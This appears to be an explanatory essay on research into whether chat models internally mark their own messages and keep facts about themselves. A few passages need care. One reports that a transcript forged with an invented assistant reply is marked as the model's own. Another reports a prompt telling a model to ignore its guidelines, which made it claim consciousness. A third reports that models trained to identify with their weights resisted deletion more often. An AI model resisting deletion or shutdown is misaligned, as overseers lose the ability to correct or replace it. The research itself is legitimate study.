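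The mark affects the model's predictions even when nobody asks about the message. At each word, a language model computes probabilities for the next one. Li and colleagues measured how much these probabilities differed between the assistant version of a message and the user and system versions, then divided that by the difference between the user and system versions. The median ratio was 5.1 in models with both levels, 1.3 in models with only a self-index and 0.46 in models with neither.

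In theory, the change in the probabilities grows with the square of the distance between the vectors when that distance is small. A model whose assistant version is twice as far from the others as they are from each other should therefore have a ratio of about four. Across the 25 models, doubling the relative distance multiplied the ratio by about three, and four is within the margin of error.

### Who wrote the message before this question?

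To test whether models recognize their own messages, Li and colleagues asked each model who wrote the previous message and offered three answers: "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. Seven models passed the test, which required them to answer "you" more often for their own messages than for either user messages or system messages, by a margin of at least 0.10.

| Model | How it answered | "You" for its own messages | "You" for others' messages, at most |
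|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Directly | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | After written reasoning | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | After written reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | After written reasoning | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | After written reasoning | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | After written reasoning | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | Directly | 0.35 | 0.12 |
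| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | After written reasoning | 0.17 | 0.05 |

"Recognizes" is a generous word for the last few rows. EXAONE failed to claim five out of six of its own messages.

All seven models that pass the recognition test have a self-index. Six others have one but fail the test. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, marks its own messages at every layer, yet when it answered directly, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for other people's. It seems to represent the difference without using it to answer the question. The remaining twelve models have no self-index and fail the test.

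No model passed the recognition test without a self-index. To see how surprising this is, suppose the two levels were unrelated, so that the seven models that passed were in effect a random selection. There are 480,700 ways to choose seven models from 25. In 1,716 of them, all seven come from the 13 with a self-index, so the probability is

1,716 / 480,700 = 0.004.

This probably overstates the evidence a little, because the seven models are not all independent. Two are Qwen3.8 models and two are gpt-oss models. The pattern also depends slightly on where the thresholds are set. Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has no self-index by the main criterion, gave "you" a probability of 0.66 for its own messages and 0.59 for others. The probability was higher for its own message in 136 of the 150 texts. This model would have been an exception if the required margin had been 0.05. It would also have counted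 as having a self-index if the threshold had been 70 per cent of texts, so it may be a borderline case on both measures.

Neither level is a by-product of general ability. Li and colleagues found no relation between a model's level and its published score on graduate-level science questions, and only a moderate one with its total size.

### Replacing the mark

Li and colleagues edited the mark in six of the seven models to test whether a model uses it when it answers, since these correlations don't show that. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with and without written reasoning, making seven configurations in total.

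At every layer, the researchers found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced a vector's values along only those directions, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on two countries. To remove the mark, they replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's, and to install it, they did the reverse.

The table shows what share of the original gap between own and user messages each edit closed. In Qwen3.8-27B's direct answers, the gap was 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. Installing the mark closed 65 per cent of it, so the model answered "you" for a user's message about half the time.

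| Configuration | "You" before editing: own / user | Gap closed by removing | Gap closed by installing | Removing along eight random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
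| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removing the mark worked in every configuration, but installing it hardly worked in GLM-5.3-Flash. Random directions served as a control, because any large enough disturbance might make a model stop answering "you". Editing them did very little in five configurations but had some effect in MiMo and EXAONE, where the gap was already small. When Li and colleagues edited 64 directions per layer instead of eight, removal along random directions closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap in five of the seven configurations. The evidence that the mark itself matters therefore comes mainly from the smaller edits.

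Those edits didn't make the models worse in general. Under every edit, the models still gave the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. In the Qwen and gpt-oss configurations, swapping the values of user and system messages made the models identify very few extra messages as their own, so the edited directions carry something specific to the assistant role.

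### Setter or guesser

A model might use the mark only when somebody asks about authorship, so Li and colleagues also used a number-guessing game in which nobody asks. Under the rules in the system message, a setter thinks of a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. Before the first guess, the setter must reply "Go ahead", while the guesser must reply with a number. The next important message is "I'm the setter for this game". The user then tells the model that it's the model's turn.

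If the announcement is in the assistant role, "I" means the model, which should reply "Go ahead". If it is in the user role, the model should guess. The words are the same in both cases, so the model must use the message's role to determine which player it is.

Li and colleagues played the game under two system messages. The second added an instruction to answer directly any question that wasn't a move in the game. They tested seven configurations under each message but could score only nine of the 14 combinations. They had decided in advance to count a combination only if the unedited model usually took the right role in eight trial games and could answer a simple question about the number of attempts. MiMo and EXAONE failed under both system messages because they acted as the setter almost every time, whoever had made the announcement. Under the first system message, gpt-oss-120b took the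 right role but failed the simple question.

For each of the nine scored combinations, the score is the percentage-point change the edit caused in the share of games in which the model acted as the setter.

| Configuration | System message | Mark removed from the model's announcement | Mark installed in the user's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | First | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | Second | 0 | +25 |
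| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | First | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | Second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | First | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Second | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | First | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Second | 0 | +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits moved the model towards the predicted part, and the other five had no effect. Random directions changed the share by at most two points. This is good evidence that the mark affects how some models act, as well as how they answer questions about authorship.

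Removing the mark eliminated the answer "you" from Qwen3.8-27B's direct answers, yet the model still acted as the setter in every game. It must have had another way to identify which part it was playing. It could have used the role marker at the start of the message, which the edits never changed.

### A mark that follows the template

Li and colleagues themselves wrote all the messages that they call the model's own, and put them in the assistant role. They did so deliberately, because the conversation is the only record a deployed model has of what it wrote earlier. As a result, the mark follows the assigned role. If someone edits the transcript to add a reply that the model never gave, the model will mark it as its own.

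Li and colleagues compare the self-index to a signal in a cricket's nervous system that dampens its response to its own chirps. But chirping itself triggers the cricket's signal, and another cricket can't trigger it by making the same sound. The model's mark is more like the `feel` command in the burning robot's program, which would accept readings from any sensor connected to it.

The mark also depends on details of the template. All seven models that passed the main recognition test have templates that add something to an assistant message besides the role name, usually an empty reasoning block (a pair of markers with nothing between them). When Li and colleagues left this block out for Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was distinct at only nine early layers, and the probability of "you" for the model's own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered directly. The drop was smaller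 with written reasoning, where the model still identified 63 per cent of its own messages as its own.

The empty block doesn't fully account for the mark. Installing the mark made models identify user messages that had no such block as their own, and two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have a self-index although their templates add nothing. Two earlier Qwen models have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, and Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops when developers train models to act as agents. But the earlier models' templates don't add the empty block, so the template may explain part of the difference.

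The twelve models with neither level show that a chat model can work without a self-index of this kind. But a model's classification can change with the layout of the conversation. Gemma-4-31B is one of the twelve in the main test, where its own message comes first. In the more natural order, where the message answers a request, it has a self-index just before its answer and passes the recognition test, although its template adds nothing to assistant messages. No other researchers have replicated these results yet.

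### Learning to speak as an AI

A chat model that can recognize its own messages may still have nothing to report about itself. Two preprints from September 2026 trace where chat models' first-person statements come from.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested small models on the same forty items at many points in their training. The first, Pythia-410M, had learned only to continue ordinary text, most of it written before chatbots were common. One group of items raised ten questions about inner life in five ways, such as directly or as part of a story about a chatbot. Of 42,500 continuations, 62 contained a first-person statement by an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. When asked "Are you conscious?", the model might continue with someone talking about meditation.

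The second model, OLMo 2 1B, is more informative because its developers published a copy after each stage of training. They first trained it on four trillion tokens of general text. They then trained it on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and afterwards adjusted it towards answers that people or other judges preferred.

| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Continuations with a first-person statement by an AI |
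|---|---|
| After general text | 1.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.1% |
| After training on preferences | 33.5% |
| Final version | 33.8% |
| Final version, without its chat template | 5.2% |

Šekrst had expected the model to learn to speak this way from the general text, which included some chatbot transcripts. It didn't, which may be because such language is much rarer in general text than in the example dialogues. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to the general training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues. Before fine-tuning, the model could already write about machines that describe themselves. Across its training on general text, 74 per cent of the first-person AI statements it produced came in continuations of the chatbot story.

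The final version described itself differently depending on the request. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it wrote that it was not in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it wrote that it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25. These were separate conversations, so the differences weren't due to forgetting earlier messages. If training had given the model one lasting description of itself, its answers should have been more consistent.

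The second preprint, *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), compared eight pairs of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and the trained version answered both with and without its chat template. Each model answered ten prompts that invited it to describe itself, ten times each. Another language model classified the answers, and its classifications agreed closely with Maczan's own on a sample of 87.

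| Condition | Disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI" | Claims of experience, such as "I feel" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Trained model without the template | 36% | 15% |
| Trained model with the template | 53% | 1% |

The template thus shifts a model from one voice towards the other without changing its weights. In three models, Maczan calculated the average difference between the internal vectors when the model was making a disclaimer and when it wasn't. Adding this difference while the models answered without the template raised the rate of disclaimers from 28 to 50 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33 to 53 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 75 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The higher rates equalled or exceeded those with the template.

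A random vector of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, it lowered disclaimers by 25 points, more than subtracting the disclaimer vector did, so the result for that model is less certain. Lowering disclaimers mostly left claims of experience unchanged, which suggests the two voices aren't opposite ends of one scale.

Both preprints used small models, and larger ones with more training may describe themselves more consistently. But the results suggest that the word "I" in a model's answer shouldn't be treated as evidence of a self file, because a model can learn when to produce first-person sentences without keeping a record of facts about itself.

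### Whose message, and whose facts

The self-index sorts messages by who wrote them, but a self file has to collect facts by who they are about. The writer and the subject are often different, as in four invented messages.

| Message | Role | About |
|---|---|---|
| "I can open only one document at a time." | Assistant | The model |
| "The archive is in Leeds." | Assistant | The archive |
| "You have access to the archive." | User | The model |
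| "I have access to the library." | User | The user |

The mark groups the first two messages together, but the model's self file would have to include the first and the third. The model should then be able to work out that it can't open two archive documents at once, and it shouldn't need a premise that the "I" in one message is the "you" in the other. If a second assistant with the same name had access to the library, that fact should go in a different file. If the user later withdrew the model's access to the archive, the self file should be updated.

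The ledger texts can't be used to test any of this because they contain no facts about the model. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that tests whether a model combines facts about itself from several messages, keeps them separate from facts about another entity with the same name, and revises them. Several studies address parts of this question.

The closest study, *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026), tested whether a model can keep a fact about itself apart from the corresponding fact about someone else. Two copies of the same model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One copy, called Theta in the main example, had to choose by reliability, and the other, Lambda, by speed. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let Theta attend to Lambda's key-value cache, the keys and values Lambda had stored for its own text, as if the two texts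 occupied the same positions.

Across all 600 versions of the task, Theta gave Lambda's surcharge every time, so it had received Lambda's information. But when asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, Theta gave Lambda's in 49.3 per cent of answers in Qwen3-4B and 49.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect if it ignored which priority belonged to whom. Rewriting Lambda's card in the third person, with Lambda named as the owner, hardly helped.

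| How Theta received Lambda's information | Qwen3-4B gave Lambda's priority as its own | Llama-3.1-8B did so |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache placed before Theta's own text | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |

Moving the cache greatly reduced the mistake in one model. Even then, the models became less likely to answer correctly when asked for Lambda's priority, so they hadn't matched each priority to its owner. Linked caches are a much stranger input than a conversation, and neither model ever made the mistake with a signed message. The models can keep the two priorities apart in ordinary text, but they seem to rely on the information's position and format. If each model had stored its own priority in a separate record, reading someone else's card should have interfered less.

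*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports that two models never attributed another person's facts to the speaker in 1,939 replies about the speaker, though one made a few mix-ups in other replies. However, telling two users apart is much like telling two characters in a story apart, and it doesn't test whether a model can tell itself apart from a user.

Long conversations can also make a model stop playing its assigned role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had pairs of models negotiate in over 2,500 conversations, for instance as a customer and a hotel. In 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, one model began to talk like its partner, so that a customer might start offering rooms. This typically happened after seven or more turns, and having the models write out more reasoning didn't reduce it. The models date from 2025 or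 earlier, and a model that talks like a hotel may still be able to report that its instructions made it the customer. But a self file should guide what a system does, and in the conversations where a model talked like its partner, the assigned role no longer did so.

Training can put facts about a model into its weights, where they affect its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, others that they were the running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. Although the dialogues expressed no wishes or values, the versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. They were also more willing than the original models to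 be shut down if an identical copy remained.

These versions apparently combined what they had learned about themselves with a new situation, which is part of what a self file is for. But they chose between options in written scenarios, and they had learned about themselves from hundreds of consistent training examples. Their choices don't show that a model can gather scattered facts about itself during one conversation.

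The archive example could be used to test whether a model has a self file. Correct answers alone wouldn't show this, because the model could retrieve the relevant facts from earlier messages when the question arrives, as models seem to do with the boxes. Researchers could edit the vectors at the user's message "You have access to the archive" so that "you" referred to the other assistant. If the model had a self file, this one edit should change every later answer and action that depended on its access to the archive, and leave its other facts about itself unchanged.
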